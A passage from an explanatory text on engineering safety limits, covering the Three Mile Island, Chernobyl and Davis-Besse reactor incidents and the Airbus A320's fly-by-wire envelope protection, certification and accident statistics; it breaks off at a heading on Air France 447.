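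The safety analysis covered a loss of coolant, but the NRC and the industry had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, in which automatic equipment does nearly everything in the first minutes. A small leak lasts for hours, during which operators can misread it. The NRC's 1975 risk assessment had already rated small leaks as a greater danger than a large break. The NRC did not class the relief valve as safety equipment, so the valve got less scrutiny than the pumps meant to make up for its failure.

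In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, which had the same make of reactor as Three Mile Island. According to the Kemeny Commission, operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because they relied on the rising water level. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power and the operators isolated the valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious followed. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. The company and the NRC both investigated, but neither gave other plants clear instructions before the Three Mile Island accident.

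The Kemeny Commission traced part of this to the NRC, which was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it did not put overall safety first. Once the agency labelled a problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants, it could license each plant without solving the problem. An operating envelope can therefore omit a cause of serious accidents that some engineers already know about. At Three Mile Island, full compliance would have kept the feedwater valves open, but the relief valve would still have stuck open.

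In 1980 the NRC adopted an action plan. Owners had to fit instruments that showed the actual position of relief valves and how close the coolant was to boiling. Emergency feedwater had to start automatically, with a gauge to show that it was flowing, and a second person had to check that valves were back in place after a test. Each shift got an engineer as an adviser. The new emergency procedures were the most important change for handling unforeseen accidents. Earlier procedures had required operators to identify the accident before they could choose the right instructions. The new ones started from symptoms, such as coolant close to boiling, and gave steps for keeping the core cooled whatever the cause. The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose jobs include passing on lessons from events like the one at Davis-Besse in 1977.

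### Chernobyl, 1986: the limit and the record

Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of a safety feature. Engineers were testing whether a turbine that had lost its steam could briefly power some of the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They should have settled this before the unit entered commercial service.

Soviet experts told an international meeting that August that the cause was an extremely improbable combination of violations by the staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers accepted most of this at first, then revised their view in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), generally known as INSAG-7, which puts much more of the blame on the reactor's design. One annex is the report of a Soviet commission under N.A. Shteynberg, which compared the design with the safety rules in force when engineers drew it up.

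Both reports centre on the limit for the operating reactivity margin, which measures how much neutron-absorbing power the control rods still have in the core. Engineers express the margin as a number of standard rods, so two half-effective rods count as one. The reactor had 211 rods. During steady operation at full power, the margin had to be at least 26 to 30 rods. Below 26, the plant's chief engineer had to authorise continued operation, and at 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down immediately.

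| Time | Margin (rods) | What the procedures called for |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | 31 | Normal operation |
| 25 April, 07:10 | 13.2 | Immediate shutdown |
| 25 April, 15:20 | 16.8 | The chief engineer's authorisation |
| 25 April, 23:10 | 26 | Normal operation |
| 26 April, 01:22:30 | 8 | Immediate shutdown |

The margin fell mainly because of xenon, a gas that forms in the fuel and absorbs neutrons. When a reactor's power drops, xenon builds up for some hours, and operators have to pull out rods to compensate. The controller of the Kiev power grid asked the plant to postpone the test, which kept the reactor at half power for much of the day. At 00:28, the power collapsed from about 500 megawatts of heat to 30 as the staff switched from one control system to another. They withdrew more rods and got it back up to 200, still well below the 700 that the test plan called for.

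Even the morning's breach is disputed. The computer program that produced the figure of 13.2 ignored the 12 rods under automatic control, and an engineer noted in the log that it was unreliable. An article in Nuclear Engineering International argues that those rods were partly inserted, so the margin was at least 15. Shteynberg's commission assumed that the staff broke the rule deliberately, but the procedures contained no instructions for when the calculation could not be trusted.

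Nobody on the night shift at Chernobyl knew that the operating reactivity margin had fallen to the equivalent of 8 control rods. Experts at another plant calculated that figure after the accident from a magnetic tape. The computer stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to process its measurements. An operator could have worked out the margin by reading the depth of each rod from the instruments, correcting for an uneven scale and adding up the results, but at low power, controlling the reactor could already take up to 1,000 manual actions an hour.

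### What the Chernobyl margin was for

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the restrictions on the margin were added after an accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975, and staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought they were meant to help control the power distribution. The core was 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across, so large that distant parts behaved almost like separate reactors, and operators needed some rods partly inserted to keep the power even. The procedures did not list the margin among the important operating parameters. One design document let a chief engineer approve operating below the minimum for up to three days, and set the absolute limit at 10 rods instead of 15.

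The margin protected the operators' ability to stop the reactor. Water in this design absorbed neutrons that would otherwise have kept the chain reaction going, so the reaction sped up when the water boiled. This effect was stronger when there were fewer rods in the core.

The rods themselves had a worse defect. Most had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod moved down, the graphite pushed out that water and sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core before the absorber arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. According to calculations made after the accident, an emergency shutdown would slow the reaction strongly at a margin of about 30 rods. At 15 rods it would have only a weak effect in the first six seconds,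 and at 7 it would speed the reaction up for the first eight.

At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button. Shteynberg's commission could not establish why, and found no recorded reading that required a shutdown. Three seconds later the instruments showed the power rising dangerously fast, and within nine seconds fuel channels were bursting.

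The Kurchatov Institute, the Soviet nuclear research centre responsible for the reactor's physics, examined 13 explanations and rejected all but the one involving the rods. But the institute that designed the reactor calculated that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel, and that something else, such as failing pumps, must have contributed. The commission had no mathematical model of its own to settle the disagreement. Its chairman later told Nuclear Engineering International that both institutes refused to give him the recorded data from the reactor's control devices. The IAEA left the question open, and said what mattered was that the rods had a defect that could have caused the accident.

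The rule required operators to shut the reactor down if the margin fell below 15 rods, but by the time it was 8, a shutdown could destroy the reactor. Obeying the rule at full power did not remove this risk. According to Shteynberg's commission, a reactor running within the rules with a margin of 26 rods could automatically cut its power after a fault, lose margin as xenon built up, and drop below 15 rods within about an hour. A shutdown after that could also have destroyed the reactor.

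The designers already knew about the rods' effect, which physicists had measured in late 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and during the start-up of Chernobyl's own Unit 4. The chief design organisation then told every plant with such reactors that it meant to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150. That limit never reached the operating procedures, and the commission found that it would still have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5 rods. In the United States, the Bases published with the standard specifications give the reason for each limit. Soviet operators had a number for the margin but not the reason for it, so they could not tell that this limit mattered more than others the plant routinely bent.

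The reactor had no alarm or automatic trip tied to the margin, although the Soviet rules of 1974 required warnings as parameters approached the point at which emergency protection acts. The designers relied on operators elsewhere too. When they found that automatic resetting of a low-water trip would cause complete shutdowns, they had operators reset it by hand with a key. The commission criticised the designers for treating the operator as a perfectly reliable part of the safety system.

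The IAEA faulted the Chernobyl staff for changing the test on the spot, without stopping to think, when they could not reach 700 megawatts. But some of the actions listed as violations in 1986 had not broken any rule. For example, no rule had prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts.

| | Before the accident | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in steady running | 26–30 rods | 43–48 rods |
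| Margin that requires shutdown | 15 rods | 30 rods |
| Calculation of the margin | Every 15 minutes | Every 5 minutes, with a display in the control room |
| Full insertion of the rods | 18 seconds | 12 seconds, plus 24 fast rods that act within 2.5 seconds |
| Lowest power for steady running | None | 700 megawatts of heat |

Engineers also redesigned the rods to remove the water beneath them, put extra fixed absorbers in the core and made the emergency protection harder to switch off by requiring two keys. The IAEA's advisers reported most of these changes on the word of Soviet officials. The main measures were announced within six weeks of the accident, which the commission took as a sign that the designers had understood the problem all along. In 1990 a Soviet specialist concluded that plant safety "cannot be based on instructions" and that reactors must shut down automatically when a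 parameter passes its limit. Governments, including the Soviet Union's, agreed a treaty on early notification of accidents in 1986, and in 1989 plant operators from East and West founded a world association to review one another's plants.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

Davis-Besse's specifications allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary, the solid metal of the vessel and pipes. Operators who found such a leak had to shut down the reactor within hours. A separate limit allowed up to one gallon (about 4 litres) a minute of leakage from unidentified sources.

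The vessel's removable steel head has 69 tubes called nozzles passing through it, most of them for the control rods. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (2008), a public brochure, attributes cracks in such nozzles to hot coolant and stress acting together on nickel alloys. The coolant contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. If coolant seeps through a crack and evaporates, the acid left behind can corrode the head's ordinary steel.

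FirstEnergy, the owner, shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002 to refuel and inspect the nozzles. ENR, a construction industry magazine, reported that five had cracks. Three of them had cracked far enough to leak, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*. On 5 March, during repairs, workers found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches (130 to 190 square centimetres) in the head. The acid had gone through all 6.63 inches (17 centimetres) of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the coolant, which it was never designed to do. The US Department of Energy's summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, describes the discovery as a matter of chance.

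Staff at Davis-Besse had seen boric acid on the reactor head at earlier refuellings and attributed it to leaky joints above. They had to inspect the head through small openings under the insulation, had not cleaned off all the deposits, and could not see the metal underneath. Rust and boric acid also kept clogging filters inside the containment building. Unidentified leakage stayed below the limit of one gallon a minute, so it triggered no warning, and the ban on boundary leakage could be enforced only if somebody found the crack.

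The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Regulation* that NRC inspectors knew of signs of leaking and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully pass them on. The agency also regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer and so inspected the plant less. The NRC was also relying on a judgement from 1993, recounted in the same NRC brochure, when it agreed with the industry that inspectors would probably detect a nozzle leak before it seriously damaged a head. That made leak inspections a safety barrier, but nobody could carry them out properly at Davis-Besse.

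In 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles in the reactor vessel head. Such cracks could let the coolant pressure shoot a nozzle out of the head. That August the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until 31 March 2002 to inspect Davis-Besse. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor by 31 December. According to an NRC staff memo, the order would have required the company to show reasonable assurance that its nozzles were free of significant defects before restarting.

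The NRC never issued the order. FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February and take extra precautions in the meantime, and senior staff accepted. In an NRC (2003) letter, one commissioner argued that drafting the order had been prudent and that the agreement had made it unnecessary. Some of the technical staff disagreed. Long, in *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision*, identifies himself as one of three who voted to issue the order.

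The Government Accountability Office concluded that the NRC's decision process lacked credibility. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether a plant should shut down, so staff used guidance written for applications to change a licence. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* reported that the agency's inspector general found officials had "strong justification" to order an early shutdown. FirstEnergy had argued that stopping early would be costly and might cause power shortages in Ohio. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, criticised the inspector general's report, and a member of the inspector general's office told ENR that the office had not accused the staff of sacrificing public safety or giving money too much weight.

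The seven extra weeks probably added little to a cavity that had been growing for years. The NRC staff's larger mistake was treating the owner's account of past inspections as evidence of the metal's condition. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted to federal prosecutors that employees had given the NRC false information about those inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million. A ban on leakage works only if leaks can be detected, and at Davis-Besse detection had come to rely on a partial view through small openings and a misleading description of that view.

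An NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. From 2003 the agency required owners to examine the bare metal of the head and test the nozzles with instruments at set intervals. Inspectors also began tracking small changes in leakage well below the one-gallon limit. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, and the NRC continued to oversee its safety culture until 2009. The replacement head contained the same alloy, and in 2010 an inspection found cracks in its nozzles before the acid had done serious damage. The owner replaced the head again the following year.

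## The Airbus A320: an envelope built into the flight controls

A reactor's operators usually have hours to act when equipment fails, so the NRC can leave much of the enforcement to people. An airliner that flies too slowly can go out of control within seconds. Airbus therefore built the limits of its A320, which entered service in 1988, into the computers that move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

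### Stall, load factor and overspeed

A wing's lift depends on speed and on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient rises with the angle of attack up to a critical angle, often 15° or a little more. Beyond that angle the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface and the lift falls, which is called a stall. A pilot who slows down in level flight must raise the nose to keep the lift equal to the weight, and the stall speed is the speed at which this brings the wing to its critical angle.

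An aircraft can also stall at a higher speed if the pilot demands more lift than its weight. The load factor is lift divided by weight, measured in g, so it is 1 g in steady level flight. Since lift grows with the square of speed:

highest load factor the wing can produce = (speed ÷ stall speed)²

An aircraft that stalls at 150 knots (278 km/h) can therefore reach 2.5 g only above about 237 knots. A hard pull stalls the wing below that speed and can overload the structure above it. Engineers design airliners to take 2.5 g without lasting damage and then add a safety factor of 1.5, so the wings should hold up to 3.75 g. Turning uses up some of this margin, because a level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1 ÷ cos φ, which is 2 g at 60°.

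Too much speed is also dangerous. The worst result is flutter, a vibration that takes energy from the airflow and can break a wing or tail in seconds.

### Computers between the stick and the tail

In older aircraft, the pilot's controls move cables, pulleys or hydraulic valves, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*. The position of the control column sets that of the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which calculate how far to move each surface.

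The flight control computers follow a rule called the control law. In the A320's normal law, pulling or pushing the stick commands a load factor, and moving it sideways commands a rate of roll. If the pilot lets go, the computers adjust the tail to hold the aircraft's path. This makes the aircraft easy to fly, but it also removes a cue that speed is falling. In a conventional airliner, the nose tends to drop as the aircraft slows, and the pilot feels a growing pull on the column. An A320 pilot feels nothing through the stick, because the computers raise the nose to hold the path. Stall protection partly makes up for the loss of this warning.

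According to Airbus, normal law remains active after any single failure. After certain double or triple failures, the computers change to alternate law, which has fewer protections, or direct law, which has none. Aircraft have crashed after such changes. FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide to a simulated A320, lists the trim wheel and the rudder pedals as the mechanical backup if all electrical power fails.

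### The protections in normal law

The table lists the A320's limits alongside the freedom that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required those limits to leave the pilot. The requirements come from the FAA's *Special Conditions* (1988), extra rules written specifically for the A320.

| Quantity | A320 limit in normal law | Freedom the FAA required |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps in | 2.5 g to −1 g | At least 2.5 g to −0.5 g |
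| Load factor, flaps out | 2 g to 0 g | At least 2 g to 0 g |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | 30° up, less at low speed or with full flap; 15° down | Enough for normal and emergency manoeuvres |
| Bank | 67° | At least 65° |
| Speed | 350 knots or Mach 0.82; about 16 knots more with the stick held forward | No interference below the overspeed warning |
| Angle of attack | A maximum just short of the stall, which varies with flap setting | 40° of bank at landing approach speed without setting off automatic thrust |

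The FAA's figures are all minimums because it was concerned that an overly tight limiter could prevent the pilot from maneuvering out of danger. EASA, the European regulator, has since drafted a condition that would require −1 g with the flaps retracted.

Load factor protection lets the pilot pull the sidestick fully back at high speed without overstressing the aircraft. Pitch protection stops the nose from rising so steeply that the aircraft loses speed too quickly for the other protections to work smoothly.

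Up to 33° of bank, the aircraft holds the angle the pilot sets. Beyond that, the pilot has to hold the stick over, and the aircraft rolls back to 33° when the pilot releases it. With the stick fully to one side, the bank stops increasing at 67°. A level turn at that angle needs about 2.56 g, which is close to the load limit.

When the aircraft goes too fast, the computers apply a nose-up command and reduce how far the pilot can push the nose down. The pilot can still slightly exceed 350 knots, for instance to dive away from another aircraft.

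Di Donato, Balachandran and colleagues point out in *Envelope-Aware Flight Management for Loss of Control Prevention Given Rudder Jam* that envelope protection does not stop a crew from flying a fully controlled aircraft into a mountain. They also note that the thresholds are fixed and do not adapt when the aircraft or the weather changes. When something exceptional happens, the protection switches off and the crew has to make the hardest decisions without it. This is partly because manufacturers find such a system easier to certify than one that adapts and must be proven safe in every case.

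### Pulling the stick fully back at low speed

Suppose an A320 is flying level at 180 knots with its flaps in and its engines at idle. It would stall at 150 knots. The pilot sees a hill ahead and pulls the stick fully back. At this speed the wing can produce no more than (180 ÷ 150)² = 1.44 g, so the aircraft cannot reach the 2.5 g limit, and the computers must control the angle of attack instead.

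1. The elevator moves and the nose rises. The angle of attack increases, and the aircraft starts to climb and lose speed.
2. The angle passes a threshold called alpha prot. From here the stick commands the angle of attack directly. With the stick released, the aircraft holds alpha prot; with the stick fully back, it goes to alpha max. The autopilot disconnects. The automatic trim also stops, so the nose tends to drop unless the pilot keeps pulling.
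3. At a threshold between those two, alpha floor, the engines receive a command for full thrust wherever the pilot has left the thrust levers. Engines at idle can take several seconds to reach it.
4. The aircraft settles at alpha max, a small margin short of the stall. The pilot can hold the stick against the stop and still bank to 45°, which may be enough to turn away from the hill.
5. Once clear, the pilot eases the stick forward and the angle of attack falls. Thrust stays at full until the crew disconnects the automatic system.

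A pilot in a conventional airliner would have to pull until the stall warning, ease off slightly and hold the aircraft just short of the stall by feel, whereas the A320 pilot gets nearly all the available lift with one simple movement. But the computers cannot create lift or thrust that the aircraft does not have, and until the engines respond, the aircraft may climb only briefly and then sink.

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost nearly all thrust after hitting a flock of geese, and its captain landed the A320 on the Hudson River. Alpha floor could not help without working engines. The aircraft was slow enough for angle-of-attack protection to be active in the last 150 feet (46 metres) of the descent. For the last 50 feet, the captain held the stick fully back, trying to raise the nose to soften the impact. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the protection inhibited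 this, and the aircraft hit the water at about 125 knots.

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). A passage reproduced in the forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson* gives the angle of attack at touchdown as 13° to 14°, below the maximum of 17.5°. An Airbus simulation indicated that the computers had weakened the captain's commands. The protection includes a damping term, which smooths out slow swings in speed and height. Here the damping opposed the captain's last pull and left about 3.5° of the available angle unused.

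Airbus had not covered this in its training. The NTSB concluded that pilots would benefit from knowing about it and recommended that the FAA require operators to teach it. The protection also worked as designed, since the captain could pull fully back near the water without risk of a stall. Without it, he might have landed more softly, or the aircraft might have stalled and dropped.

### Hard limits and soft limits

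The A320's main protections are hard limits, which the pilot cannot override through the stick. Boeing chose soft limits for its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777. If a 777 pilot banks past a set angle, a motor makes the control wheel much harder to turn, but the pilot can still turn it by using more force. According to Aviation Today (1999), the pilot gets visual and audible warnings as well as heavier controls, and can exceed 2.5 g if necessary.

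Boeing argues that the pilot should have final authority because no designer can foresee every emergency. Airways, a trade magazine, describes this approach as "command, don't constrain". Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft development for the Air Line Pilots Association, defended it in a report that Aviation Today quoted. He acknowledged that exceeding 3.8 g may damage the aircraft, but argued that hitting the ground would damage it more.

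The benefit of an override depends on speed. If the aircraft that stalls at 150 knots is descending towards an airport at 250, its wing can produce at most (250 ÷ 150)² ≈ 2.8 g, so a pilot who overrode a 2.5 g limit would gain about a tenth more lift. At 180 knots an override would gain nothing, because the wing would stall before reaching the limit. At 300 knots the wing could produce 4 g, and an override could let the aircraft clear a ridge it would otherwise hit, but airliners seldom fly that fast near the ground. The terrain argument for an override is therefore sound, but it applies to fewer situations than its popularity suggests.

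Dive recovery is a better example for Boeing's side. In 1985 the crew of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, lost control over the Pacific and fell about 30,000 feet (9 kilometres). They pulled out at around 5 g and landed with a badly damaged tail. A 2.5 g limit might have kept them from pulling out in time. Supporters of hard limits can answer that bank protection would probably have prevented the roll that started the dive.

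Airbus uses hard limits mostly to help pilots in sudden emergencies. A pilot who must avoid something at once can move the stick straight to its stop and get the best safe performance, without judging how hard to pull. With soft limits, a frightened pilot may stop short when the controls stiffen, or may pull too hard and stall. Hard limits also save weight because, according to SKYbrary, protection against overstress lets designers make some components lighter. The aircraft then relies partly on its computers to keep loads within what the structure can bear.

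During the A320's certification, one commenter asked the FAA to require an override, citing studies in which pilots said they wanted one. The FAA refused, saying that the limits were wide enough for safe manoeuvring and that the aircraft drops its protections after certain failures. The FAA's rule on load factor favours neither Airbus nor Boeing. It does not require a limiter, but if a manufacturer sets one beyond the structure's design limit, the controls must give the pilot a strong physical warning. Pilots do not always prefer the approach used in the aircraft they fly. FullWings (2004), a Boeing pilot, leans "very slightly" towards Airbus's approach in *B777 FBW flight envelope protection*, a post on a pilots' forum.

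### Finding where the edges are

Engineers first estimate the edges of the envelope by calculation and with models in wind tunnels, where they measure lift, drag and turning forces over a range of speeds and angles. These results are provisional because a small model does not behave exactly like the full-size aircraft. Engineers use them in a simulator to develop the control laws, and correct the figures as flight tests produce data.

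Test pilots begin in the middle of the predicted envelope and work outwards in small steps. To check for flutter, the crew holds a steady speed and shakes the structure with a sharp control movement, and engineers measure how quickly the vibration dies away. If the damping is strong and close to the prediction, the team tries a speed a few knots higher. If it is falling sooner than predicted, they stop and revise the model. The tests go beyond the speeds allowed in service, so the airline's limit lies within the range that test pilots have already flown.

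A working stall limiter would keep test pilots from reaching the point of stall, which they need to find. Airbus therefore switched off the A320's protection during development flights and demonstrated stalls with the flaps retracted and extended.

The FAA held that engineers could not establish flutter speeds for an aircraft with failed equipment more accurately than within 15 per cent, so it required an analysis showing no flutter up to at least 1.15 times the design cruising speed. This applied even though the speed limiter should keep the aircraft well below that speed. For a design cruising speed of 350 knots, the analysis would have to show no flutter up to about 402 knots.

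### Showing that the computers will keep working

The A320's protections rely on computers, sensors and electrical power, so the manufacturer had to show that these would not fail together. The FAA required the loss of the whole electronic control system to be "extremely improbable" if it would prevent a safe landing. Under the agency's guidance, that means about one chance in a billion per flight hour.

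Nobody can test for that directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead estimate how often each part fails and calculate the chance that enough of them fail at once. The 1988 conditions for engine controls give a simple case. Electronic controls had to match older ones, which lost control of thrust about once in 100,000 hours. If the A320's two engines fail independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour is

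(1 ÷ 100,000) × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 1 in 10 billion

The multiplication is only valid if one cause cannot disable both. Two identical computers with the same programming error would fail together, so Airbus used two types of main flight control computer, with different makers and processors. Two computers of one type mainly control the elevators and ailerons (the surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft), and three of the other type control the spoilers and back up the elevators. Inside each computer, one channel calculates the command and another, with separately written software, checks it. If the two disagree by more than a set amount for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. All the software teams still worked from Airbus's description of what the aircraft should do, so a mistake in that description could end up in every channel.

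Outside causes can also disable several computers at once. The FAA noted that Airbus had separated the computers and their wiring in case of an electrical fire. It required critical systems to keep working in strong radio fields, tested at 200 volts per metre across most frequencies, and through simulated lightning of 24 strokes in two seconds. If normal power fails, a generator driven by a small propeller drops into the airflow, and batteries supply power for the seven seconds or so before it starts. The FAA refused one commenter's request for a complete mechanical backup, partly because military aircraft and the space shuttle already flew by wire.

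Pilots had to rate how the aircraft handled under combinations of faults that were still possible. The ratings, from best to worst, were satisfactory, adequate and controllable. Controllable meant that the pilot could get back to a safer condition but could not count on landing from there. The A320 was the first aircraft on which the FAA used such ratings systematically for control system failures.

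The FAA also required monitoring of the systems in service to check the estimates against experience. Two commenters asked it to delete this requirement, one saying that such monitoring was already standard procedure. The FAA kept it because the A320's structural calculations depended on the computers' actual reliability. If the computers failed more often than predicted, the agency could require more maintenance or tighter operating limits.

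### Rules written for one aircraft

When a design has features that the existing rules do not cover, the FAA can write special conditions to reach an equivalent level of safety. Airbus applied for the A320's certificate in 1984, under rules written for aircraft that a pilot could stall. Some of those rules set take-off and landing speeds as multiples of the lowest speed reached in a stall, and an A320 with working protection never gets that slow.

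The FAA replaced that speed with one based on the wing's greatest lift at 1 g. The old minimum was usually about 6 per cent lower, because a stalling aircraft is already dropping and its wing carries less than its full weight. The multiples had to shrink to match:

- for landing approach, 1.3 × 0.94 ≈ 1.22, which the FAA set at 1.23;
- for climb after take-off with one engine failed, 1.2 × 0.94 ≈ 1.13.

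The speeds that pilots flew hardly changed, but they were now based on a quantity that engineers could define for a protected aircraft. The FAA also dropped the requirement for a stall warning while the limiter works. If the limiter fails, the aircraft must give a warning at a set margin before the stall.

The regulators and the industry disagreed about alpha floor. Automatic full thrust is useful in an emergency and a nuisance in an ordinary turn, and one commenter wanted the FAA to guarantee only 20° of bank after take-off before it could come on. The FAA required 25°. A banked wing works harder, as if the aircraft were flying straight at a lower speed, which is the real speed times the square root of cos φ. At 1.13 times the stall speed, this gives:

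- with 25° of bank, 1.13 × √cos 25° ≈ 1.076 times the stall speed;
- with 20° of bank, 1.13 × √cos 20° ≈ 1.096 times the stall speed.

Alpha floor may come on only below these figures. The FAA calculated that at the higher figure, a pilot climbing straight ahead on one engine would be about four knots from triggering it, a margin that a gust could easily use up. The lower figure also nearly matches the one for a landing approach at 40° of bank, so the same setting works for both.

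High-speed protection allowed the A320 to have a lower design dive speed, which allows a lighter structure. The ordinary rule calculated this speed by assuming that an upset puts the aircraft on a path 7.5° steeper for 20 seconds before the pilot recovers. The A320's computers start to recover sooner, and the FAA accepted a calculation that took account of this. In return, Airbus had to consider a 15° dive with a delayed recovery, keep the 15 per cent flutter margin and show that the aircraft was strong enough after the protection failed. For such failures, the safety factor on the structure ranges from 1 to 1.5 and is higher where failure is more likely.

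An A320 crashed in France in June 1988, after the aircraft's European approval but before its American certification. The FAA then accepted a late request for the flight recorder to store more data because, unlike on earlier aircraft, investigators cannot infer what the pilot did from the position of the control surfaces.

The 1988 conditions apply only to the A320 and its derivatives. The FAA has since issued separate sets for the A380, the A350-900 and the Dassault Falcon 6X business jet. When Airbus fitted new wingtips to the A320 family, the FAA decided that the aircraft needed new conditions on dive speed. The A321neo XLR, a long-range version, got conditions on stall protection and alpha floor in 2024. Each design change raises the question of whether the earlier demonstration still holds.

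### Accident rates by generation

The main evidence that envelope protection saves lives is Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which covers Western-built jets with more than 40 seats from 1958 to 2025 and sorts them into four generations. The third, from 1980, has electronic displays and computerised navigation, and includes every Boeing 737 since the 737 Classic. The fourth, from 1988, has fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection.

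| Fatal accidents | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All causes, per million flights, ten-year average | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Loss of control in flight, per million flights, ten-year average | 0.06 | 0 |
| Loss of control in flight, average since entry into service | Baseline | 91% lower |

Generation 4 aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, enough to take their record seriously. At the older group's recent rate, every 100 million flights would bring about six fatal losses of control. The ten years without one exclude an A330 that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 and an A320 that crashed in the Java Sea in 2014, both after losing their protections.

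Airbus did the analysis itself, and it makes the aircraft that flew 79 per cent of generation 4 flights in 2025. The comparison is also not a randomised experiment. The newer group's aircraft are younger on average, and they flew later, when training and regulation had improved. Airbus credits training, regulation and safety culture for part of the long decline in accidents. Insurers are also more likely to write off a damaged older aircraft, because the repair bill may exceed its value. This inflates the rate of hull losses among older aircraft, but not the rate of deaths.

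Runway accidents give a rough idea of how much these other factors matter, because envelope protection has little to do with most of them. The rate of fatal accidents in which an aircraft runs off the runway is 60 per cent lower in generation 4 than in generation 3. Airbus attributes this drop to newer systems that warn of an overrun, but only 18 per cent of the fleet carries them. If general improvements had also cut losses of control by 60 per cent, their rate would be 40 per cent of the generation 3 figure. It is actually 9 per cent, so something else has removed over three-quarters of the remainder. Envelope protection is the most likely cause, although a single comparison cannot prove it.

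Airbus's category for loss of control excludes accidents caused mainly by a system failure. If a faulty sensor led a protection to push the nose down, the accident could therefore count under system failure, and the 91 per cent would include the benefits of protection but not all of its harm. The rate for all causes avoids this problem, but it leaves out accidents that investigators have not yet classified, including the loss of a Boeing 787 in June 2025 that killed 260 people.

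We cannot tell from these figures whether hard limits are safer than soft ones, because generation 4 combines Airbus types with the Boeing 777 and 787, and with Embraer's E-Jets, whose protection is narrower. In the forum thread *Envelope Protection, Automation, etc. comparison*, a pilot replying to Pugachev Cobra (2010) listed only two E-Jet functions that override the pilot, one limiting the angle of attack and one preventing the tail from striking the runway. Comparing the A320 with the 737s built in the same years would be fairer, because airlines use them on similar routes, but it would only compare having protection with having none. The best comparison of hard and soft limits is probably between Airbus's long-range types and the 777 and 787, but fatal losses of control on those aircraft are so rare that one accident could reverse the result.

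## Flights on which envelope protection was lost or acted wrongly

Envelope protection can fail in three ways. The flight computers may withdraw it after detecting unreliable sensor data, as they did on an Air France A330 minutes before it crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. They may act on false data, as on a Qantas A330 in 2008, when they pushed the nose down and threw passengers against the ceiling. Pilots used to protection may also fly badly without it, or expect it to do more than it can. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Computers that withdraw protection at the first doubtful reading will seldom push the nose down by mistake, but they will more often leave a surprised crew to fly without it.

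### From normal law to direct law

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation bureau BEA, gives the clearest account of how the protections are lost. It covers the crash of an Air France A330, a larger relative of the A320.

| Control law | Stick forward or back | Stick sideways | Protection against a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands a load factor | Commands a rate of roll | Computers hold the wing below the stalling angle |
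| Alternate 1 | Commands a load factor | Commands a rate of roll | Warning only |
| Alternate 2 | Commands a load factor | Moves the ailerons and spoilers directly | Warning only |
| Direct | Moves the elevators directly | Moves the ailerons and spoilers directly | Warning only |

In alternate law, the aircraft responds to a pull on the stick much as it did before, but a pilot who keeps pulling can stall it. The stall warning is a voice repeating "stall", a cricket sound and a light. Further failures lead to direct law, as does lowering the landing gear in alternate law on the A320. The A330 also has a law for extreme attitudes, such as a bank of more than 125°. This law gives the pilot the greatest possible roll control and stops the automatic trim.

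Doubtful airspeed is one cause of the change. The A330 measures its speed in three ways, and the computers normally use the middle value. If one value differs too much from the others, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject both and change to alternate 2. They also change if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second. This test matters because several probes could ice up together and give the same wrong speed.

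### Air France 447: protection withdrawn

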